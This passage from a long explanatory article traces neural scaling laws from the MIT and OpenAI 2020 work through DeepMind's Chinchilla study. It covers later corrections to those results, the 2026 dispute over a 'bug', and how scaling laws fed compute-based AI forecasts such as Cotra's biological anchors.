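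They also tried extrapolation, which the Baidu researchers had not reported. For ImageNet, they fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and predicted the error of every larger combination. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For WikiText-103, a collection of 100 million words from Wikipedia, the average was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so the standard deviation better indicates how accurate a single prediction is.

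The forecasts failed when the small networks did little better than guessing, or when there were fewer measurements than constants to fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings the same at every size. Their study therefore took much less computation than Baidu's, which searched for good settings at each step, but their large networks may have performed worse than they would have with better settings.

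They pointed out that the formula also shows how to reach a target error with the least compute. For a fixed number of passes through the data, training compute is proportional to m × n. For a given error, this product is smallest when α times the data term equals β times the model term. They did not take this further, but their fitted exponents for WikiText-103 (0.74 for data and 0.56 for parameters) imply that the best model size grows as compute^0.57. The two smaller text datasets give exponents of 0.70 and 0.82, so the method was published before the OpenAI paper, but the value of the exponent was far from settled.

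### OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI released the paper by Kaplan and colleagues on 23 January 2020. They say in a footnote that the MIT group's paper appeared after they had finished their own work.

Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers, which predict each token by weighing information from all the earlier tokens in a fixed window, here up to 1,024 tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. It contained 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, and they kept 660 million of those tokens for testing. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or roughly six passes through the full dataset.

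These parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A transformer with one layer and a width of 8 has 768 parameters by this count, but with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its embedding table adds about 400,000 more. Kaplan and colleagues found that networks with different numbers of layers followed different curves when they counted the table, but nearly all fell on one line when they left it out.

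### Three power laws

They fitted one law for each quantity, on the assumption that the other two were not holding the model back:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / compute)^0.050

Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. For the first law, the researchers trained networks of many sizes almost to convergence on the full dataset. For the second, they trained a 36-layer network of about 700 million parameters on portions of the data and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. For the third, they plotted the training curves of many networks against compute and took the lowest loss at each amount of compute.

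| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1 million times |

The first law gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct next token. Ten times as many parameters would lower the loss to 1.93 and raise that probability to about 14.5%.

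The exponent of 0.050 for compute includes a correction. The raw measurements gave 0.057, but every run used the same batch size, which wasted compute in some. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches, and recommended the corrected law for predictions.

None of the three formulas sets a minimum loss above zero. The researchers knew that the trends must eventually flatten, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no sign of it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, reported that the power law for compute continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

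The laws also held for text unlike the training data. On books, Wikipedia and a broader sample of the web, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell with model size at almost the same rate. LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Baidu had used, predicted tokens near the start of the context window as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

### How much depth and width matter

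A transformer can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones with the same number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that this choice made little difference to the loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

A 3% difference in loss from the network's shape is small compared with the effect of a thousandfold change in size. But the exponents are so small that lowering the loss by 3% through size alone takes nearly 50% more parameters, so a laboratory paying for one large run would still want to get the shape right.

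Later researchers disagree about whether deeper or wider networks are better. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that a 36-layer model consistently outperforms a 9-layer model when both have 1.01 billion parameters. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues for wider networks. In its experiments at a fixed width of 512, the loss fell from 3.543 with 8 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24, although the deepest network had the most parameters. The 0.033 rise is weak evidence, since Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of 0.02 to 0.05 between repeated runs of the same network. The two results are compatible if depth helps up to a point. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Petty and colleagues that found diminishing returns from depth at a fixed size.

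### Combining data and parameters

The separate laws for data and parameters don't cover a model that is short of both. For that case Kaplan and colleagues proposed:

loss = [(Nc / parameters)^(0.076/0.103) + Dc / tokens]^0.103

The fitted constants are Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. With unlimited data the second term disappears and the formula reduces to the law for parameters, while with unlimited parameters it reduces to the law for data. Kaplan and his colleagues chose this form partly because a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, should only multiply the loss by a constant. They also expected the effect of limited data to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of tokens once data is plentiful, because the noise in a sample shrinks at that rate, but they admitted this argument was weaker.

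If a laboratory with 2.2 billion tokens increases its model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss under the formula falls from 2.87 to 2.62, or 8%. With unlimited data it would fall by 16%, so the limited data removes about half the improvement.

To keep this penalty below the random variation between runs, the dataset must have at least 5,000 × parameters^0.74 tokens. A model with a billion parameters would need about 23 billion tokens, and one eight times as large would need only about five times as many. The MIT group's fit for WikiText-103 implies almost the same exponent, 0.76, which is encouraging because the two groups worked independently and used different formulas. But the MIT group's fits for smaller text datasets imply exponents of only 0.42 and 0.22.

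The joint formula fitted well except on the smallest subset of the data, about 20 million tokens. One pass through that subset took only 40 training steps, and the models began to memorise it very early in training.

### Why OpenAI recommended larger models

To work out the best use of a compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues needed to know how the loss falls during a training run. They fitted this formula for models with plenty of data:

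loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.077 + (2,100 / steps)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is how much further training could still reduce the loss. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model lowers the first term but can train for fewer steps, which raises the second.

If the model grows by 1% and the number of steps shrinks by 1%, the first term falls by 0.077% and the second rises by 0.76%. At the best model size these changes cancel, so the second term must be about a tenth of the first. A developer should therefore stop training when the loss is about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

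This ratio has to hold at every budget. If the model becomes ten times as large, the first term falls by 16%, so the second must also fall by 16%. The second term has a much larger exponent, so this takes only 26% more steps.

Batch size should grow as well. Beyond a "critical" batch size, adding examples to each step brings little benefit, and Kaplan and colleagues found that this critical size doubles whenever the loss falls by about 13%. A model ten times as large should therefore train on batches about 2.3 times as large. Together with the increase in steps, this requires 2.9 times as much data. Total compute rises about 29 times, mostly because of the larger model.

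The formula thus implies that the best model size grows roughly as compute^0.7. When the researchers instead looked for the best model at each level of compute in their training curves, they found:

best number of parameters ∝ compute^0.73

tokens needed ∝ compute^0.27

Under OpenAI's scaling laws, a model trained with ten times the compute should be more than five times as large and use less than twice as much data. For one petaflop/s-day of compute, the laws give 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. Extended to 1,000 petaflop/s-days, they give about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter.

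Most researchers at the time trained smaller models almost to convergence. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their method would use 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss as a model whose training stopped at 2% above its converged loss. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so a developer who misjudged the size would waste little compute on any one run. Because results vary so little near the best size, that size is hard to locate, and a small bias in each estimate could change the exponent relating best size to compute.

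The advice looks like the reverse of Baidu's finding that the best network grows more slowly than the dataset, but the two assume different limits. Hestness and colleagues fixed the amount of data, whereas the OpenAI rule is for a developer with plenty of text and limited compute, who can leave a large model only partly trained. With ten times as much data, Baidu's word models needed about 5 times as many parameters, while the OpenAI rule calls for about 500 times as many.

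### A contradiction in the laws

If data grows as compute^0.27, as the rule prescribes, the laws for compute and data can't both hold indefinitely. The data law makes loss proportional to data^(−0.095), so loss can fall only as compute^(−0.026), while the compute law has it falling as compute^(−0.050). At some point, the compute law must therefore predict a lower loss than the data law allows for any model trained on that much data.

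Kaplan and colleagues discovered this themselves. They estimated that the two curves cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate is sensitive to the constants used, which vary within the paper. The data requirement is given in one place as 2 × 10^10 × compute^0.27 tokens, which puts the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, and in another as 4 × 10^10 × compute^0.26, which moves it to about 10^5.

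At least one of the laws must therefore fail at or before the crossing. The researchers also conjectured that a model at this point has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 an estimate of the error floor of language. Nothing in their measurements supports this conjecture over a simple mistake in one of the exponents.

Such a mistake is most likely to be in the rule for allocating compute. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that data and model size should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. If data grows at that rate, the data law gives an exponent of 0.0475 for compute, so the two curves become almost parallel and the contradiction nearly disappears.

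### What the researchers were unsure of

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues list other reasons for caution. They had done little work on small datasets and had not varied dropout or tried training on altered copies of the data. Their compute estimates left out the computation used to compare tokens across the context window, which matters for narrow models with long windows. They were not confident that their formula for batch size would hold at much lower losses, and they might have failed to tune an important setting.

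The learning-rate schedule is a caveat to the rule for allocating compute. In most runs, the learning rate fell gradually to zero over the full 250,000 steps, and the researchers had noticed that the last part of this decline lowers the loss. The loss midway through a long run may therefore be higher than a shorter run would have reached with its own complete schedule. The researchers acknowledged that a short run might benefit from a higher learning rate, which they had not tried.

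They also had no theory to explain the laws, and wrote that this made it difficult to know when to trust the laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed an explanation for the data exponent that starts from how far back in a text a model can find useful clues.

The connection between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, as distance^(−β). A model has to detect this connection against random noise in the training data, and the noise shrinks as 1/√tokens. The greatest useful distance therefore grows as tokens^(1/(2β)). The remaining uncertainty about the next token, above the floor, falls with the length of usable text as length^(−γ). Substituting one expression into the other gives:

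loss − floor ∝ tokens^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted slope closely matched the measured learning curves of two kinds of transformer, on a collection of short stories in the style of children's books and on Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any constant to get this match, but they had to estimate γ from a trained model's losses because counting long passages directly is not feasible. Their theory covers only data, so the laws for model size and compute, which Kaplan and colleagues had called "especially mysterious", need a different explanation.

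### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020 an overlapping OpenAI team tested whether the laws were peculiar to language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, video, combinations of pictures and captions, and the answers to mathematics problems. A power law in compute fitted each of these tasks, this time with a floor:

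| Data | Exponent for compute | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | none found | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.64 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The exponent falls as images become more detailed, as the theory of Bahri and colleagues would imply if larger images vary in more independent ways. For the smallest images, models with a billion parameters came close to the floor, so the team could see where the curve bends instead of guessing. Even with GPT-3's results, the team could not estimate a floor for language.

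Larger models remained useful even as the loss approached its floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, the classification error kept falling as a power law with model size, well past the point where the original loss had levelled off. In making their last small improvements at predicting pixels, the models had evidently learned more about what the pictures showed.

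Image and mathematics models worked best when their width was about 5 times their number of layers, compared with about 100 times for language models. This ratio mattered more than the language results had suggested.

The researchers did not expect the exponent for the best model size to be so similar across tasks, at around 0.7. They took this as support for the advice to spend most new compute on larger models. But they measured it in much the same way each time, by reading the best model off a set of training curves, so a bias in the method could have produced similar exponents across tasks. They also left out the correction for batch size. When they re-examined the contradiction between the data and compute laws using small images, they found it again and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might change at larger scales.

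### What was new in 2020

Compared with the Baidu work, the January 2020 paper covered fewer kinds of data but more of the quantities that a developer controls:

| | Baidu, 2017 and 2019 | OpenAI, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Translation, language, images, speech | Language |
| Networks | Recurrent and convolutional | Mainly transformers |
| Range of data | 400-fold for language | About 1,000-fold |
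| Range of model size | Up to about 1,600-fold for speech, 1,400-fold for images | About 2-million-fold |
| Loss and data | Power law | Power law |
| Loss and compute | Estimates for five targets | Power law over eight orders of magnitude |
| Best model for a fixed compute budget | No rule | Parameters grow as compute^0.73 |

OpenAI's main advances were the law for compute and the rule for allocating it. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had estimated compute only for particular targets. OpenAI also tested a far wider range of model sizes and used transformers, the networks that language researchers were adopting. But its range of data was only about two and a half times as wide as Baidu's.

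Earlier work had found the power law in data, and the MIT group had been the first to publish a joint formula for data and parameters. Hestness had reported in 2018, before OpenAI, that larger networks need fewer training steps.

The data exponents are nearly identical, at 0.095 for OpenAI's transformers and 0.094 for Baidu's character models, but the match is weak confirmation. Baidu's models predicted single characters, while an OpenAI token averages about four. Converting characters to tokens would not change the exponent, because it would only multiply the loss and the amount of data by constants. But the choice of unit also changes the task, because it determines the vocabulary and how much text the model can see. Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.066 for models that predicted whole words from the same collection of text.

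A token lies between a character and a word, so an exponent between 0.066 and 0.094 would also have been unsurprising. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.103 instead of 0.095 when they fitted data and parameters together. Loss fell slowly with data across the experiments, by roughly 4% to 7% per doubling, but the match to within 0.001 is probably a coincidence.

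## How to divide compute between model size and data

OpenAI and Baidu measured similar rates of improvement from extra text, but their results imply very different ways to spend a bigger compute budget. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind gave a third answer, in a study known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. For a laboratory that gets 100 times as much compute, the three answers are:

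| Study | Exponent for best model size | Growth in parameters | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | about 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Baidu, 2017 (word models) | 0.41 | 6.6 times | 15 times |

If compute increases a hundredfold, OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 makes the model about 29 times as large and leaves a factor of about 3.5 for the data. DeepMind's exponent gives a factor of 10 for each. The size of Baidu's best word models grew as data^0.69, which makes compute grow as data^1.69. The same increase in compute therefore allows 100^(1/1.69), or about 15, times as much data and a model about 6.6 times as large.

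The Baidu row is only suggestive, because Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for a fixed dataset rather than the least compute needed to reach a given loss. The calculation also assumes that every model made the same number of passes through its data. OpenAI and DeepMind, however, gave different answers to the same question, so at least one of them was wrong.

### DeepMind's three estimates

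Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. The researchers estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as compute^0.50.
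2. They set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each budget and compared the final losses. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments. The exponent was 0.46.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less data. The largest of the nine budgets, 3 × 10^21 operations, is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, one with 5 billion on 100 billion tokens, or one with 16 billion on 31 billion tokens. The smallest of these models lacks capacity and the largest has to stop training too early, so loss is lowest at a size in between. By DeepMind's estimates, the best size for this budget is about 5 billion parameters.

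The formula in the third method is the one the MIT group had used in 2019, without its correction for guessing:

loss = floor + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

As the MIT group had pointed out, compute goes furthest when α times the model term equals β times the data term. To keep that balance as compute grows, the two terms must shrink at the same rate, which gives:

best number of parameters ∝ compute^(β / (α + β))

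A smaller α therefore means the model should grow faster, because when loss falls slowly with model size, keeping the two terms in balance takes many extra parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeatedly refitted their curves to random samples of the runs to see how much the exponents varied. In the fixed-budget experiment, the middle 80% of estimates of the model-size exponent lay between 0.462 and 0.534. At those values, with 100 times the compute, the best model would be 8 to 12 times as large, far below OpenAI's estimate of 29 times. They repeated the experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally.

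When parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the ratio between them stays roughly constant. The first method gives about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21 trillion for one with 1 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The training took 5.76 × 10^23 operations, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. The three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that much compute.

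OpenAI's laws give roughly 800 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. At one petaflop/s-day, a budget at which OpenAI had trained models, its laws give 1.3 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method gives about 0.85 billion. The two rules nearly agree at that budget but differ by a factor of about 12 at Gopher's, because their slopes differ and the gap widens the further they are extrapolated.

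Hoffmann and colleagues tested their forecast by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had used. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large and varied test collection. The researchers put less weight on this result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which made it more likely that some of the test passages were in its training data.

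The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget. It is weaker evidence for the exponent of 0.5, since a model with 40 or 100 billion parameters might have done as well as Chinchilla or better. The researchers had no other runs at that scale or at intermediate scales. They also slightly changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of training text, which may account for some of the improvement. A smaller test, at 10^21 operations, compared the model sizes that each rule recommended, and DeepMind's choice did clearly better.

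### Why OpenAI's answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had measured most losses partway through one long schedule, which made shorter runs on less data look less effective than they were.

This explanation is still common. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes OpenAI's bias to using early training results from models that had not converged. But Hoffmann and colleagues did not train their models to convergence either. The July 2026 essay *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* points out that Porian and colleagues tested the schedule explanation in 2024 and rejected it, because they reproduced DeepMind's result even with a constant learning rate.

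Two groups reproduced the discrepancy in 2024 and traced it to other causes. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song focused on OpenAI's decision to leave the embedding table out of its parameter counts. The table made up about 40% of the smallest model in the DeepMind study (16 million of about 42 million parameters) but only about 1% of the largest. From the smallest model to the largest, the total parameter count grows about 360-fold, but the count without the table grows almost 590-fold. Leaving out the table therefore makes the same improvement in loss seem to require a much larger increase in size, which lowers α.

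Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, report that Pearce and Song's estimate of α rose from 0.135 to 0.366 when they included the embeddings. If β is 0.37 in both cases, the formula for the best model size gives an exponent of 0.73 without the embeddings, which is OpenAI's answer, and 0.50 with them, which is DeepMind's.

Porian and colleagues found three causes:

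- **Final-layer compute:** OpenAI's estimate of compute left out the output layer, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. This made small models look cheaper than they were.
- **Warm-up:** training starts with a low learning rate that rises over the first steps. OpenAI's warm-up was too long for small models, and used up much of a short run.
- **Tuning:** OpenAI did not adjust the optimiser's settings to the size of the model. A batch of half a million tokens, for example, leaves a run on a small budget with very few updates.

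All three distort the results most at small budgets, where they make the best model look smaller than it is. This makes the line from small budgets to large ones too steep. An error of 0.23 in the exponent is hard to notice over a short range, but over a millionfold increase in compute it changes the recommended model size by a factor of 24.

The two explanations overlap, because the output layer is as large as the embedding table and many models use the same weights for both. But the groups disagree about the size of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues report that including the output layer raised Porian and colleagues' estimate of α by only 0.080, compared with 0.231 for Pearce and Song. Both corrections go in the same direction, but it is less clear how much of the discrepancy comes from how parameters were counted and how much from how OpenAI trained its small models.

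### A mistake in one of DeepMind's fits

DeepMind's own methods did not fully agree. For Gopher's compute budget, the first method put the best split at about 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or 22 tokens per parameter. The third put it at 40 billion parameters, which implies about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. The third method's range for its exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow, since the fixed-budget method's range was about 70 times as wide.

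In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of DeepMind's data, repeated the third fit and challenged its confidence intervals. The problem arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error across runs instead of summing it. The fitting program adjusts the formula's constants until the error stops falling by more than a set tolerance. Averaging does not change which constants fit best, but with 400 runs it makes each improvement 400 times smaller, so the program stopped before it found them.

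The DeepMind researchers acknowledged the mistake. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* notes that the corrected fit agrees with the other two methods, which makes the case for 20 tokens per parameter stronger than it was in 2022.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the reported parameter counts of 50 DeepMind models all differed from the counts they calculated by applying the standard formula to the models' published dimensions. The difference averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. They refitted the scaling law with the reported counts, the standard ones and a third set from a formula that matched 44 of the 50 reported values. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. With the standard counts it was slightly more stable, falling by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 1.2.

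They then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every parameter count by the same number changed the ratio but not the exponents. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model distorted the results much more, because it changes small models by a larger percentage. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction produced α values from 0.199 to 0.481. With β again at 0.37, the exponent for the best model size would range from 0.65 down to 0.43. Leaving out the embedding table is an error of roughly this kind, so the test supports Pearce and Song's explanation as well as DeepMind's result.

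### The 2026 dispute over a "bug"

In the summer of 2026, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI, published a blog post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. According to *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news article by 新智元, the post opens by claiming that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. Sander Dieleman of DeepMind shared the post and commented that the bug had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on models that were too big and undertrained. The article went further and suggested that OpenAI had deceived the whole field.

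According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Almeida admits in the post to having missed the problem too and asks only for a corrective note on the 2020 paper.

The word "bug" fits only some of the problems. Leaving the output layer out of the compute estimate was an accounting error. The long warm-up and untuned settings were weaknesses in the experiments, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that they might have failed to tune something important. They had also said that they did not count embeddings. The Chinese article puts much of the blame on the learning-rate schedule, the one explanation that Porian and colleagues had ruled out.

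Dieleman's point about wasted compute is easier to defend. The five large models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared with Chinchilla had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but none had trained on more than 300 billion tokens. One of them, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under DeepMind's first method, a model of that size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as OpenAI used.

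### Why developers now train small models for longer

Many developers have since trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. The training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth more than Chinchilla's. By DeepMind's estimates, a model with about 75 billion parameters would have made better use of the same training compute.

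Meta's choice makes sense because a popular model has to answer a very large number of requests. Running a finished model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so use matches training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B needs only about a ninth as much compute per token as Chinchilla, so the savings in use can make up for the extra training. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

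A developer with plenty of compute but limited text has a reason to train a larger model than the Chinchilla ratio gives. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied training on a fixed dataset, which is closer to Baidu's question. They found that the best model size keeps growing with compute if developers also make more passes through the data, use much stronger weight decay and combine the predictions of several models. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio gives 250 billion parameters. Their law, extrapolated very far to 10^29 operations, gives about 7,000 times as many in total.

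Hestness and colleagues removed most regularisation. They might have found a different exponent for model size if they had kept more of it, which is another reason not to read their result as a rule for dividing compute.

### What survived from 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues kept the power-law form in all three of their methods, with a floor in the formula for loss. It led them to a much better model at 190 times their largest fixed compute budget. They also agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that a developer with limited compute should stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

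Hoffmann and colleagues lowered OpenAI's exponent for how the best model size grows with compute from 0.73 to about 0.5. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models, because their plot of best model size against compute on logarithmic axes bent downwards at the largest budgets.

Estimates of the best ratio of data to model size also vary between studies. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they vary partly because researchers used different formulas, training set-ups and fitting methods. Many of the papers also left out details needed to repeat the fit. A laboratory planning a large run can still expect its losses to follow a power law, but it needs its own small runs to find the constants.

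## Forecasting from compute and how predictable scaling proved

Laboratories use scaling laws to plan large training runs. From 2020, forecasters also used them to estimate when AI could do most of the work people do. They based their estimates on training compute because it is easy to count and its price has fallen fairly steadily for decades.

A compute-centric forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute a developer could afford in each future year, from trends in chip prices, budgets and algorithms.
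2. Use a scaling law to convert that compute into a loss.
3. Work out what a model with that loss could do.
4. Find the year in which developers can first afford enough compute for the ability in question.

OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws only predict a model's loss from its training compute. They don't predict how much compute future models will be trained with, or whether a model with a loss of, say, 1.7 can write a working program.

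### Why a law for data was not enough

A forecaster with only a learning curve could not have converted compute into loss. Under Baidu's exponent of 0.066 for word-level language models, training on 100 times as much text lowers the loss by 26%. To predict when that would happen, the forecaster would also need to know how much compute the larger dataset requires, which depends on how fast model size grows with the data.

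The rules that researchers have found for model size give very different answers. The last column of this table assumes that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a recent rate from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander:

| Rule for model size | Compute needed for 100 times the data | Time until it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's word models, 2017 | 2,400 times | 6 years |
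| DeepMind, 2022 | 10,000 times | 7 years |
| OpenAI, 2020 | about 26 million times | 13 years |

OpenAI's rule for dividing compute turned out to be wrong, but a forecaster needs some rule of this kind. The Baidu researchers also had one, but they used it to estimate the resources needed to reach accuracy targets, not when someone would reach them.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on compute is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

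Cotra was in close contact with the OpenAI researchers. Kaplan and colleagues thank Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, for feedback on their drafts. Cotra writes that the forecast came out of discussions with Christiano and with Dario Amodei, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, though its conclusions are Cotra's own.

The report estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several possible answers:

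| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median estimate, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs seconds or minutes of experience per data point | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with hours or days per data point | 3 × 10^34 |
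| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with months or years per data point | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra put 65% of the weight on the three neural-network anchors together and 10% on the possibility that every anchor was too low. The estimates for these networks come from a formula:

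training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. K × P^α is the number of data points a model with P parameters needs.

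For a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, for example, Cotra assumed 10^11 operations per subjective second, a horizon of one hour and about 3 billion parameters. The formula gives about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $200 million, so Cotra was not surprised that nobody had trained one.

A transformative model would be far larger, with about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, so the exponent α makes a big difference. Cotra consulted both the OpenAI and the Baidu papers, which gave conflicting values:

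| Exponent α | Basis | Growth in data for a model 1,700 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | OpenAI's rule for dividing compute | 16 times |
| 0.74 | OpenAI's rule for avoiding overfitting | 250 times |
| 0.8 | Cotra's median | 380 times |
| 1 | Results from learning theory | 1,700 times |
| 1.39 | Baidu's measurements of the best model size | 31,000 times |

Cotra gave the OpenAI results more weight because they came from regularised models and concerned the data needed to reach a target loss. Baidu had removed most regularisation and looked for the largest model that a dataset could support without overfitting.

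Cotra used the scaling laws mainly to estimate how much training data a network as powerful as the brain would need. The calculation assumes that such a network, trained on enough data, would have roughly the brain's abilities, and it never forecasts a loss.

To convert compute estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median of 2052 to 2050.

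### What Chinchilla did to the forecast

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1. Cotra acknowledges in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the estimate of 0.8 relied significantly on the OpenAI paper.

The correction made Cotra's forecast date later, by a few years in Jacob Hilton's estimate. If a transformative model must be 100,000 times as large as then-current models, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the training compute by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Hilton gave this calculation in a comment on the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist's 2022 post about the Chinchilla paper.

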